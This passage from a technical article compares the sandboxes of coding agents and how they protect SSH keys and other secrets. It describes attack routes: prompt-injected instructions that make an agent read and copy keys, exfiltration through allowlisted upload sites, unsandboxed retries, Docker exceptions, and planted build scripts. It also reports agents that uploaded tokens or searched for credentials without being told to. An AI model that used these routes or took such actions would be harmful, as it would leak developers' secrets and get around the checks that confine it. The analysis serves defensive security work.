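OpenAI's *Sandbox* says Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. For folders under version control, it recommends a mode that lets the agent write to the project. For other folders, where a bad edit is harder to undo, it recommends read-only mode.

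*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide from August, describes both modes as able to read anywhere. OpenAI's *Permissions* supports this indirectly. Its example policy for confining reads to the project adds a rule denying access to the root of the disk, which would be unnecessary if the default already denied that access.

Blocking the network by default gets in the way of ordinary work. Course slides from UT Austin recommend a Codex configuration with the network switched on because installs fail without it. Students who copy that configuration keep the limit on writing but lose the network block that would stop a command from uploading a key.

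#### Cursor

Under Cursor's recommended mode, shell commands run inside the sandbox if they can work within its limits. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, while those that need more access go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow them. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier sometimes allows commands it should block and blocks commands it should allow.

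According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, `~/.ssh`, where SSH keys are usually stored, is always readable under the default read setting. Cursor added a stricter option on 1 October 2026 but didn't make it the default.

The first version of the sandbox had no network access, but the current default allows nearly 100 domains, mainly for downloading packages and developer tools. The list includes `github.com`, where anyone with an account can also publish files.

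#### Zed and Gemini CLI

Zed's sandbox seems to be on by default, since Zed describes a setting that turns it off but none that turns it on. On Linux, Zed may still run a command unsandboxed, with a warning in the output, if Bubblewrap is missing or can't work. Codex is stricter on macOS, where it won't run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. Kilo's *Sandboxing* describes a similar rule for the Kilo coding agent, whose sandbox is off by default and doesn't restrict reading.

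*Gemini CLI configuration* shows that Google's command-line agent runs without a sandbox by default. On macOS, turning the sandbox on selects the `permissive-open` profile. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, this profile limits writing to the project but allows broad reading and network access. The configuration reference also lists a sandbox network setting that is off by default. It isn't clear how this setting interacts with a profile that leaves the network open, so a user who depends on either should test it.

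Gemini CLI can also run in a Docker container, which starts from a separate set of system files and adds only the project folder. The SSH key isn't in the container unless the user puts it there. This protects secrets much better by default, although the agent can still read a `.env` file inside the project.

Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* says that Gemini CLI stopped serving individual accounts on 18 June 2026 and directs those users to Antigravity. Company subscriptions continue. Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows that the replacement's sandbox is also off by default and that the agent asks for approval before it runs commands.

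### Parts of an agent outside the sandbox

In Claude Code and several other products, these limits apply to shell commands but not to everything else the agent does. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, University of Vermont guidance updated on 31 August 2026, explains that if the model calls the built-in Read tool, the harness opens the file itself, outside the sandbox. If the model instead calls the shell command `cat`, which prints a file, the harness starts a new process inside the sandbox to run it. The university says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

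If the developer adds `~/.ssh` to the sandbox's list of folders that commands may not read, `cat` fails on the SSH key. The sandbox rule doesn't apply to the Read tool, which follows Claude Code's separate permission rules. The developer can instead add a permission rule that forbids the Read tool to read the folder. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code copies that rule into the sandbox's policy, so it blocks both `cat` and the Read tool.

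The permission rule is much weaker with the sandbox off, because the harness can then check only the text of each shell command, and the text of a test command doesn't show whether a library it loads has been tampered with. With the sandbox on, the operating system checks each file access when it happens.

Network rules have a similar gap. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit Claude Code's built-in web tool. But if the developer permanently allows that tool to fetch from a domain, sandboxed commands can reach that domain too. A permission meant for reading a web page can therefore let a command send data to the same site.

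Claude Code's sandbox also doesn't cover hooks, local MCP servers or language servers (which analyse code to find errors and suggest completions). These run with all the user's rights, so a malicious MCP server could read the SSH key without having the model run anything. OpenAI likewise says that MCP servers, app connectors and browser control have controls separate from the Codex command sandbox. Zed's sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, but not its other tools or the rest of the editor.

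Cursor's read setting applies to both the agent's file tools and its sandboxed commands, so choosing the stricter option closes one of these gaps. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. This puts every part of Claude Code behind one boundary, but any secret placed inside that boundary is still exposed.

#### Leaving the sandbox after a failure

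When a sandboxed command fails in Claude Code, the model may request to run it again outside the sandbox, with no file or network limits. In Manual mode, the user normally sees a prompt first, but not if they have already allowed a matching command. For example, a rule allowing every `curl` command, which sends requests to websites, would let `curl` run outside the sandbox without a new prompt. Users can turn these retries off.

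Cursor sends such retries to its classifier. Gemini CLI shows a dialog listing the extra folders or network access the command needs, and approval applies only to that run. This grants less access than removing the sandbox would, but the user still has to judge whether the request makes sense.

Some tools, including Docker in Claude Code, never work inside the sandbox. Developers who need Docker can list Docker commands to run outside the sandbox. A broad exception lets the agent do anything Docker can, including starting a container with access to the whole disk. This can undo the limit on writing and any limit on reading.

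### Protected files inside the project

An agent needs to edit the project, but some files in the project folder affect what happens outside the sandbox. The clearest case is Git hooks, which are scripts in `.git/hooks` that Git runs automatically, for example just before a commit. If a sandboxed command could write one, the developer's next commit from an ordinary terminal would run it with the developer's full rights, and it could then replace the SSH key. Git's configuration file carries a similar risk because it can name programs for Git to run.

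The agent's own settings are sensitive for the same reason. A command that could edit `.claude/settings.json` might grant itself more access or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. The products protect different files:

| Product | Main files in the project that sandboxed commands cannot change |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Git hooks and configuration, Claude settings, skills and agents, shell start-up files, and editor settings |
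| Codex | All of `.git`, and the `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Cursor | Git hooks and configuration, Cursor and Claude settings files, and editor settings |
| Zed | All Git metadata |

Codex and Zed protect all of `.git`, which is safer but less convenient. Git has to write there to record a commit, so the agent can't commit from inside either sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect only the dangerous parts, which requires their makers to find every one. Claude Code also guards against a command that creates files named `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` at the top of the project. Together, these would make Git treat the project folder as a repository's internal folder, with its own hooks and configuration.

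The lists also differ on the agent's instructions. Claude Code makes its project skills and commands read-only, while Cursor leaves its equivalent folders writable. This lets Cursor's agent update them, but an instruction planted there could also survive into later sessions. Cursor protects Claude Code's settings files as well as its own. OpenAI's list for Codex doesn't include Claude Code's files, so if a developer uses both agents, Codex could change Claude Code's settings.

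No list can cover every file that might later run outside the sandbox, because the agent has to be able to edit source code and build scripts that the developer will eventually run. In Zed's example, an agent edits a Makefile (a file of build commands) inside the sandbox, and the developer then runs it in an ordinary terminal. An editor's language server may also run part of a Rust project automatically while analysing it. Zed recommends reviewing the agent's changes before committing them, but the language server may already have run the code by then.

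### Overwriting and reading the SSH key

Suppose the agent has followed the instruction in the library's README and is trying to use the SSH key. The table compares Claude Code, with its sandbox on and sandboxed commands approved automatically, with Codex in its usual mode for a version-controlled project. Neither has any user-added rules. The results follow from the two companies' documentation and Vaughan's description of Codex.

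| Command | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| `echo broken > ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which overwrites the key | Fails | Fails |
| `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which prints the key | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first command fails because the key is outside the writable folders. Either agent may then ask for permission to run it outside the sandbox, and if the developer agrees, the key is gone. The second command stays within the sandbox's limits, so it runs without a prompt.

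Turning on Claude Code's sandbox with automatic approval can remove a check on reading. In Manual mode, the built-in file tool asks the developer before opening a file outside the starting folder, but a sandboxed `cat` command opens the same file without a prompt. With the sandbox off, Manual mode would normally ask before running an unfamiliar script, and the developer might notice that the script opens the key.

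A user can check the Codex result by putting `codex sandbox macos` or `codex sandbox linux` in front of a command. In Claude Code, the user has to ask the agent to run the command, because commands the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

Neither sandbox would let `curl` send the key to an unfamiliar website without further approval. But the key is already in the output of `cat`, so it goes to the model's maker with the next request. The harness sends that request from outside the command sandbox, so blocking the command's network access doesn't stop it.

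The agent could also copy the key into a new file in the project folder, which needs no network access. The sandbox allows both reading the key and writing to the project, and the developer might later publish the file with the rest of the code. Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down would forbid the copy, but these sandboxes check each file access separately and don't track what the process has already read.

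## Why reading is usually left open

If sandboxed commands couldn't read the SSH key, they couldn't copy it into the project. Agent makers still let commands read most files, for four main reasons. Development tools need files from all over the home directory, nobody can write a complete list of secrets, early worries about agents were mainly about deletion, and users stop reading approval prompts when there are too many.

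### Tools that depend on the home directory

The command that runs the developer's failing test may need to read much more than the project folder. The Python or JavaScript interpreter may be in the home directory, along with a cache of downloaded libraries and the settings for git. If the sandbox allows reading only inside the project, the command may fail before the test starts, with an error that doesn't mention the sandbox.

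Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, written for an open-source project that uses Claude Code with a read allowlist, describes one such failure. Some developers sign their commits with an SSH key. The signing program found the public key but reported that the private key was missing, because the sandbox had blocked its connection to `ssh-agent`, a background program that holds unlocked private keys. The fix on macOS was to let commands read and connect to the socket that `ssh-agent` listens on, which few people would guess from the error.

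Even people who want to restrict reading accept that agents need some files outside the workspace. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives the example of `~/.zshrc`, which holds commands the macOS shell runs at startup. Developers often put tokens in it, so a file the tools need may also contain a secret.

It is unclear how much of an agent's work a read restriction would prevent. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) tested an agent under several sandboxes on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the agent completed 77.9% of its runs in a sandbox that allowed everything and 2.2% in a strict one. But the strict sandbox also made the whole file system read-only and allowed network access only to package repositories, so the result doesn't show how much blocking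 reads alone would lower the completion rate.

A third sandbox, modelled on Claude Code's, blocked writing to important configuration files and limited network access to commonly used sites. The agent completed 64.8% of its runs in this sandbox. Makers impose these limits on writing and network access even though they also prevent some work.

### OpenAI's Windows sandbox

*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by Wiesen, describes how OpenAI weighed compatibility against protection. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access without approval. OpenAI wanted the same default as on macOS and Linux, which left reading open, so the team planned to allow open reading before it chose any Windows technology.

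The team considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all:

| Feature | How it works | Why OpenAI rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| AppContainer | Confines an app to resources it declares in advance | Codex runs shells, Git, Python and whatever else a task requires, so its needs aren't known in advance |
| Windows Sandbox | Starts a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop | Codex has to work with the user's own files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature |
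| Integrity labels | Stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files | Codex could write to the project only if the project had a low label, which would let every other low-integrity program write there too |

AppContainer and Windows Sandbox would both have kept commands away from most of the home directory. Integrity labels would have left it readable.

#### Why integrity labels restrict writing

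Since Windows Vista, each process has had an integrity level, such as low, medium or high. Files have levels too, and Windows treats an unlabelled file as medium. By default, a process cannot write to a file above its own level, even if the user's ordinary permissions allow it. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* gives the example of an email attachment that runs at low integrity and can read the user's data but not change it.

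Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that the mechanism's main purpose was to stop untrusted code from tampering with the user's data and, through it, the system. Microsoft did not make preventing disclosure a goal. Programs running under one account constantly share information, for example through copy and paste, and Microsoft thought rigid barriers between them would badly affect compatibility.

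Windows has a rule against reading upward, but it isn't the default. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* gives protecting a process's memory as one use of the rule. File access usually resembles Biba's ring policy, which restricts writing upward but allows reading at any level. Microsoft also warned that the integrity mechanism was not meant as an application sandbox.

#### A second check for writes

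OpenAI built its sandbox on write-restricted tokens instead. Windows gives every process a token, which records the user and groups it acts for. Each user and group has a security identifier, or SID, and each file has an access control list of the SIDs that may read or change it. A write-restricted token carries an extra list of SIDs, which Windows consults only for writes:

- **Reading** succeeds if the file's access control list lets the user or one of the user's groups read it.
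- **Writing** succeeds if the file's access control list lets the user or one of the user's groups write to it, and also lets at least one SID on the token's extra list do so.

For its first version, OpenAI created a SID called `sandbox-write` that belongs to no real user. OpenAI added it to the extra list, along with the SIDs for "Everyone" and the current login session. The setup program then gave `sandbox-write` permission to change the project folder, except for `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

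If a sandboxed command tries to overwrite the developer's SSH key, Windows refuses because the developer's account has permission but none of the SIDs on the extra list does. If the command tries to read the key, Windows checks only the account's permissions and allows it.

Microsoft's *Write-restricted token* explains that an older kind of restricted token applies the second check to all types of access. With that older token, OpenAI would have had to grant read access to every program, library and settings file that a command might need. Microsoft considered it laborious to work out even the writes that a Windows background service needs, and those services do a much narrower range of work than a coding agent.

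#### Restoring access to the user's files

The first version ran commands under the developer's own account and needed no administrator rights, but it could not reliably block network access. It set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and put dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` ahead of the real ones. A program could bypass both measures by opening its own connection.

Windows Firewall could enforce a block, but its rules can't match processes by an artificial SID. A rule for the developer's account would also have affected the developer's other programs. OpenAI therefore accepted the need for administrator rights and created two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Commands now run under one of these accounts, still with a write-restricted token, and the firewall blocks outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`.

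The new accounts also changed what commands could read. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, which contains that person's documents, settings and keys. According to Wiesen, even simple reads would have failed in many cases. OpenAI expected the sandbox to read whatever the developer could, so its setup program gave the new accounts read access to the developer's profile and the main Windows and program folders.

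OpenAI did protect one secret from the start, the new accounts' login credentials. The setup program encrypts these credentials and stores them where the accounts can't read them. Blocking access to a known secret was therefore practical, at least when no development tool needed the file.

The added permissions soon interfered with SSH, because OpenSSH rejects private keys that other accounts can read. In February 2026, OpenAI's *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs* changed the setup program to skip ten folders when granting read access, including `.ssh`, `.aws` and `.docker`. The stated reason was the OpenSSH problem, and the explanation didn't mention theft. OpenAI later stopped granting access to the profile folder as a whole.

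After these changes, a command running under a sandbox account shouldn't be able to read an SSH key in its usual folder, unless the developer has opened it some other way. The protection doesn't cover the fallback sandbox. Codex uses the fallback when it can't create the new accounts, and runs commands there under the developer's own account, for which OpenAI kept full read access. OpenAI's *Windows* also documents a command, `/sandbox-add-read-dir`, that developers can use to open another folder for the current session when a command fails because of a blocked read.

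### Incomplete lists of secrets

The usual limit on writing is a short rule that lets commands write only to the project and a temporary folder. If the maker has overlooked a folder that some tool needs to write to, the tool fails and the user finds out. A deny list of secrets fails less visibly, because everything keeps working when the maker has overlooked a location, and the secret there stays readable.

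OpenAI ran into this problem with its ten excluded folders. A developer can keep an SSH key anywhere and name its location in the SSH configuration file. OpenAI gave the example of a key at `~/.keys/devbox`, which none of the exclusions covered. It proposed reading the SSH configuration to find such keys, but that would not find a password in a spreadsheet or a token pasted into someone's notes.

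Reading and writing differ less than this makes it seem. Makers also need lists for writing, to protect files such as Git hooks inside the project. A read allowlist could be as short as the write rule, permitting only the project and system folders. The difficulty would then be tools that break because they need other files, rather than secrets that makers forgot to block. This is the compatibility problem again.

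An incomplete deny list can still stop many thefts, because attackers also work from lists. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware, for example, searched standard places such as `~/.ssh`. Blocking those places would make the easiest searches fail, though it would not protect the key in `~/.keys`.

### Early concern about deletion

Deletion was an obvious danger when coding agents first became popular. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a coding tool wiped a software company's database. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code at launch could read files without asking but needed approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic called this the simplest possible defence.

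The same priorities appear in newer features. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews risky actions in place of the user. The built-in file-reading tools run without this review because they can't change anything. OpenAI's Windows documentation warns that full access could lead to destructive actions and data loss, but the warning doesn't mention leaked secrets.

Fear of deletion can't be the whole explanation, because makers restricted network access too. Wiesen says that without network limits, malicious code could send data from the machine to the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of both kinds of harm from the company's internal records of agent misbehaviour. One agent deleted remote Git branches after misunderstanding an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third met a login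 error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it could use.

The last two cases involved no attacker. Anthropic attributes them to overeager attempts to finish a task, so an agent's read access is a concern even for a developer who never opens an untrusted file.

### Approval prompts that users stop reading

If a harness blocked reading by default and asked the user about each exception, starting an interpreter could trigger many prompts, because it can open hundreds of files. People also approve nearly everything they are asked about. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

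Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

Anthropic also tested people's attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

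Anthropic used these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had a stake in the outcome of the comparison. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be on their own machines, because a bad command in the test environment would not have harmed their files. Reduced care doesn't easily explain why refusals became rarer as prompts accumulated, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

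Anthropic reports that the operating-system sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84% with reading left open. It gives no equivalent figure for a sandbox that restricts reading. That figure would depend mostly on what happens after a blocked read. If the kernel returns an error, the user sees no prompt, and the block doesn't affect a task that doesn't need the secret. But if the agent then asks to run the command again outside the sandbox, as Claude Code can, the user sees a prompt after all.

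### Users who turn protection off

Makers also have to consider that developers may abandon a sandbox that gets in their way. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. This shows impatience with prompts, but not necessarily with sandboxes.

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed developers before building a sandbox for macOS. The 80 respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. Sixty-eight of them used AI coding agents. Asked whether they had used "an isolation environment" for those agents, 26 said they currently used one (38.2%), seven had stopped and 35 had never used one. They could choose more than one answer to the questions that followed:

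| Respondents | Selected answers |
|---|---|
| 33 current and former users, on difficulties | Setting everything up from scratch (8), getting networking to work (8), sharing files with the main system (7) |
| 7 former users, on whether it was worthwhile | Security benefit not worth the effort (6) |
| 35 people who had never used one, on reasons | Never considered it (21), knew of no good options (11), benefit not worth the effort (9), agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient (7) |

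The complaints about setup and file sharing somewhat support the compatibility argument, because both problems arise when a sandbox leaves out the user's home directory. The answers from former users also support it, but only seven former users responded. The survey did not ask about blocking reads, and most current users ran Docker's sandbox or a full virtual machine, which isolates far more than a rule against reading `~/.ssh` would. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

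The most common reason people had never used a sandbox was that they had never considered it. These people get whatever protection their agent provides by default, so they have the most to gain from a safer default that doesn't interrupt their work.

The 38.2% figure is a poor estimate of overall sandbox use. A third of the respondents worked in security, and Prasakis thinks adoption among ordinary developers is probably much lower. But some people who answered "never" relied on their agent's built-in sandbox, and 26 respondents used Codex, which sandboxes commands by default. The survey probably measures the use of separate isolation tools better than sandboxing as a whole. Prasakis describes the survey as informal and treats the results as signals, not as statistics about all developers.

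### The case for closing reads by default

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, recommends blocking reads outside the project. Open reading lets an attacker explore the machine and find secrets and private source code, and the team argues that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls in place. It proposes three levels of control:

1. A company-wide deny list blocks highly sensitive files that the sandbox doesn't need, and users can't override it.
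2. An allowlist opens only the outside files that tools strictly need, preferably just while the sandbox is starting.
3. The sandbox blocks all other reads outside the project unless the user approves them.

The third level protects secrets that a deny list misses. It would make a key in `~/.keys/devbox` unreadable even if nobody had thought to block it, and a missing permission would be noticed because a tool would break. The second level suits `~/.zshrc`, which the shell reads once at startup. It suits interpreters and libraries less well, because commands open them throughout a session. It also does not protect a token that `~/.zshrc` has already put into the environment.

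The proposal is weakest on approvals. NVIDIA warns that users get into the habit of accepting prompts, but it also wants a new approval every time an exception is needed, with no saved answers. That can work only if exceptions are rare, which requires a good allowlist. NVIDIA also treats read restrictions as less urgent than other controls. Blocking reads outside the project is only "recommended", while network limits, a ban on writing outside the project and protection for configuration files are mandatory.

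An Anthropic exercise from February 2026 makes a stronger case. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that check whether an action matches the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work, and it named both network controls and file boundaries that block access to `~/.aws`.

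Anthropic already blocks Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, from reading most of the user's disk. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder from that disk. Credentials stay in the main system's keychain. This contrast with Claude Code fits the compatibility argument, because office work depends less on tools scattered around the home directory. Stronger isolation also made Cowork's first version less reliable. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable.

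Of the four reasons, only compatibility still supports open reading after these replies, and it justifies less access than the current defaults allow. It is a reason to let commands read system folders, interpreters, libraries and caches, but not to let a test read a browser profile or `~/.aws` when it never uses them. Approval fatigue is a reason to refuse such reads without asking the user, and the difficulty of listing every secret is a reason to use an allowlist. Concern about deletion explains why makers dealt with writing first, but it is no reason to leave secrets readable now. Those who still prefer open reads can argue that a stolen secret is harmless if the command can't send it out.

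## Limiting the network instead of limiting reads

A secret reaches an outsider only if some process can read it and some channel leads from that process to the outsider. For a secret *s* and an outsider *o*:

leak(*s*, *o*) requires read(*s*) and channel(*o*)

A command can leak an SSH key only if it can both read the key and send it to an outsider, so blocking either step is enough in principle. Agent makers can therefore leave reads open and restrict the network instead.

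Limiting the network has some advantages over blocking reads. It covers every secret at once, including the key in `~/.keys/devbox` that OpenAI's list of folders missed and the GitHub token in the environment. Like the usual limit on writing, the rule can be short, and people notice its omissions because tools break. NVIDIA treats network limits as mandatory partly because an attacker who can't reach arbitrary sites needs a further exploit to get data out.

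Closing every channel is hard because some pass through a site the user trusts and others open only after the agent has finished.

### How an egress proxy works

Turning the network off completely would stop the agent from downloading libraries. Sandboxes that allow some traffic usually send it through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all outgoing traffic must pass through. Suppose the developer's agent runs `npm install`. Anthropic describes how Claude Code's proxy handles such a request:

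1. The command has no direct route out. On Linux, it runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
2. Claude Code sets environment variables, such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, that contain the proxy's address. `npm` reads them, contacts the proxy and requests a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
3. The proxy compares that hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
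4. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its network address, connects and passes data in both directions. If the name is on the deny list, the proxy refuses. For any other name, Claude Code normally asks the user, or refuses if the user has set a strict allowlist.

The security comes from blocking the direct network route, not from setting the proxy environment variables. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox was easy to bypass because it left that route open. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the variables, so they fail inside the sandbox even when the user has allowed the host they need.

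The proxy checks a name before looking it up, so the earlier attack that hid API keys in a `ping` command's name lookup should fail. It then checks the address it gets back and refuses the connection if an allowed name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses. Without this second check, a command could use the proxy to reach local services that trust anything on the same computer. OpenAI has a similar check in Codex but warns that it doesn't fully prevent an attacker from changing where a name points after the check.

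Asking the user has the same weakness as other approval prompts, and an approval in Claude Code normally opens the site to every later command in the session. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model lists the sites a command needs, a classifier reviews them together with the command, and approval covers only that command. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) allows expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also blocks a few outright, such as `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text, so blocking them doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

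Codex users have to turn on both network access and a separate network proxy to get this kind of filtering, because without the proxy, commands have unrestricted network access. The students who copied a configuration with the network on could enable the proxy and list only the sites their installs need.

### Allowed sites that accept uploads

An allowlist controls which sites a command can contact, but not who can read what the command uploads there. Claude Cowork allowed traffic only to a list of domains, but Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports that the security company PromptArmor found a way around this. One allowed domain accepted uploads and used the same hostname for every account, so a command could upload the user's files to someone else's account.

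Lists meant for downloading software often have this problem. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset called "Common dependencies" for the cloud version of Codex. It includes package registries, which accept uploads, and `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `bitbucket.org`, where anyone with an account can publish. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes research in which API keys could leave an agent sandbox through approved channels, including GitHub and npm.

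Even so, an allowlist stops an attacker who hasn't planned for it. OpenAI gives the example of a GitHub issue with hidden instructions to run a script that sends the developer's latest commit message to `httpbin.org`. That site isn't in the preset, so the request would fail, though an attacker who knew the preset would choose a site on it.

Two kinds of narrower rule make this harder:

- **Limits on request types.** Codex cloud can restrict commands to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which mostly retrieve things, and block POST and PUT, which commonly send them. Some downloads break as well, because git uses POST even to fetch code over HTTPS. A GET request can still carry data in its web address, so the limit works best when an attacker can't see the requests that reach the allowed site.
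- **Limits on paths.** GitHub lets administrators restrict its Copilot cloud agent to part of a site. An entry for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` covers everything under that address but not `project-2` on the same host. An entry for the bare domain covers the whole site and its subdomains.

GitHub acknowledges that its firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Even an incomplete firewall can therefore alert a developer to an agent that has started following someone else's instructions, whereas successful leaks usually leave no such sign.

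### Traffic the proxy cannot read

Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts it with the TLS protocol. A proxy that doesn't decrypt this traffic can identify which host the program requested and roughly how much data passed, but it can't read the path, the type of request or the contents. It therefore can't enforce either of the narrower rules. If the agent uploads the SSH key to an allowed site, the connection looks much like any other to the proxy.

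The proxy also has to rely on the hostname that the program provides. Claude Code's proxy does this by default, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could exploit it to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

A proxy can see more by decrypting the traffic, examining it and encrypting it again. Programs in the sandbox then have to accept the proxy's own certificate as proof of identity, and some reject it. Claude Code has an experimental decryption option, but it inserts credentials into requests and doesn't filter the traffic's contents. A user who wants filtering can substitute another proxy, but that proxy must do all the checking because Claude Code's domain lists and prompts don't apply to traffic sent through it.

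Decrypting traffic helps most with enforcing rules about paths and request types. It is less reliable for spotting secrets, because a program can encode or encrypt a key before sending it, as the Nx malware did.

The proxy may also have flaws. Researchers found flaws in several sandbox boundaries in 2026, including one in the network filtering of a widely used sandbox (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

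### The model's maker as a recipient

Turning off network access for every command doesn't keep a key on the machine if a command prints it, because the harness still sends the command's output to the model's maker. A developer who runs the model locally avoids this, but the major commercial coding agents rely on remote models.

Most developers have agreed to send source code to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not attackers, but they probably haven't agreed to send a production password. If they do send one, the risk depends on how long the company keeps the text and who can access it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps Claude Code data from individual accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user lets it use the data to improve models. It normally keeps data from business accounts for 30 days, and some organisations can arrange for it to keep nothing.

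Such arrangements can change. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, for safety work. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that this applies even to several business customers that already had zero-retention agreements. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* points out that zero retention governs what happens to data after it arrives but doesn't stop the data from being sent.

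Claude Code also keeps a plain-text transcript of each session under `~/.claude/projects/` on the user's machine, for 30 days by default. If a key is printed during a session, the transcript will contain a copy of it, which a rule that protects only `~/.ssh` doesn't cover.

#### Grok Build

A harness can send much more than the model needs. In July 2026, a researcher publishing as cereblab recorded the traffic from Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent. Arize and Axios report that one task needed about 192 kilobytes of traffic with the model, while Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to company storage, including the project's whole git repository and its history.

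The fake credential that the researcher had planted in a `.env` file appeared unaltered in the captured traffic. The upload also included a file that the researcher had told the agent not to open. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload, because the setting only controlled whether SpaceXAI could train on the data (The Hacker News, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes a user who ran the tool in their home directory and reported that it uploaded their SSH keys and password manager's database.

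SpaceXAI stopped the uploads and promised to delete the data. Axios points out that developers may still need to replace any exposed credentials, since deleting the data doesn't prove that nobody copied them. The captures don't show whether anyone at SpaceXAI looked at the data or trained a model on it.

A command sandbox could not have prevented this, because the harness did the uploading. A developer can put the whole harness behind a network allowlist, but the list must include the model's server, so the harness can still send data there. Keeping secrets out of the harness's reach is more dependable because it works whatever the harness sends.

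### Files that run after the agent has finished

An agent with no network access can still write code that sends the key later. If it adds that code to the project's test script, the code will run outside the sandbox when the developer next runs the tests in an ordinary terminal with network access, as with the Makefile in Zed's example.

Blocking reads inside the sandbox doesn't stop this either, because the test script doesn't need the key until it runs outside, where the sandbox's rules don't apply. The leak condition still holds, but it has to cover every process that runs code the agent wrote, including those the developer starts later.

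Limits on writing files prevent the easiest versions of this attack. NVIDIA gives the example of `~/.gitconfig` and `~/.curlrc`, the settings files for git and the download tool `curl`. An attacker who can change the web addresses in them can redirect sensitive data without accessing the secret itself. Claude Code lets users turn off all its file restrictions and rely on the network ones alone. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then rewrite the files that the sandbox normally protects and give itself more access on the next run.

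#### How secrecy and integrity depend on each other

Bell and LaPadula's rules are independent of Biba's, but secrecy and integrity support each other on a real machine because the software and settings that protect secrets are also files. Stoneburner (2001) explains in *Underlying Technical Models for Information Technology Security* that once someone has tampered with a system, its owner can no longer expect the mechanisms that keep secrets to work. Someone who learns the administrator's password can also probably bypass the mechanisms that prevent tampering. NIST, the US standards agency that published the document, withdrew it in 2018 because newer frameworks had replaced its model, but this reasoning doesn't depend on the rest of the model.

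The altered test script shows how a change to a file can expose a secret. A stolen secret can also let someone change files. If the developer's GitHub token permits changes to code, a thief can use it to add a back door to the developer's projects on GitHub. The local sandbox can't prevent this, because the altered files are on GitHub's servers and GitHub accepts the token as proof that the change is legitimate.

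Some malware alternates between the two. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the cycle:

1. A developer installs an altered package.
2. The package's code steals credentials for publishing other packages.
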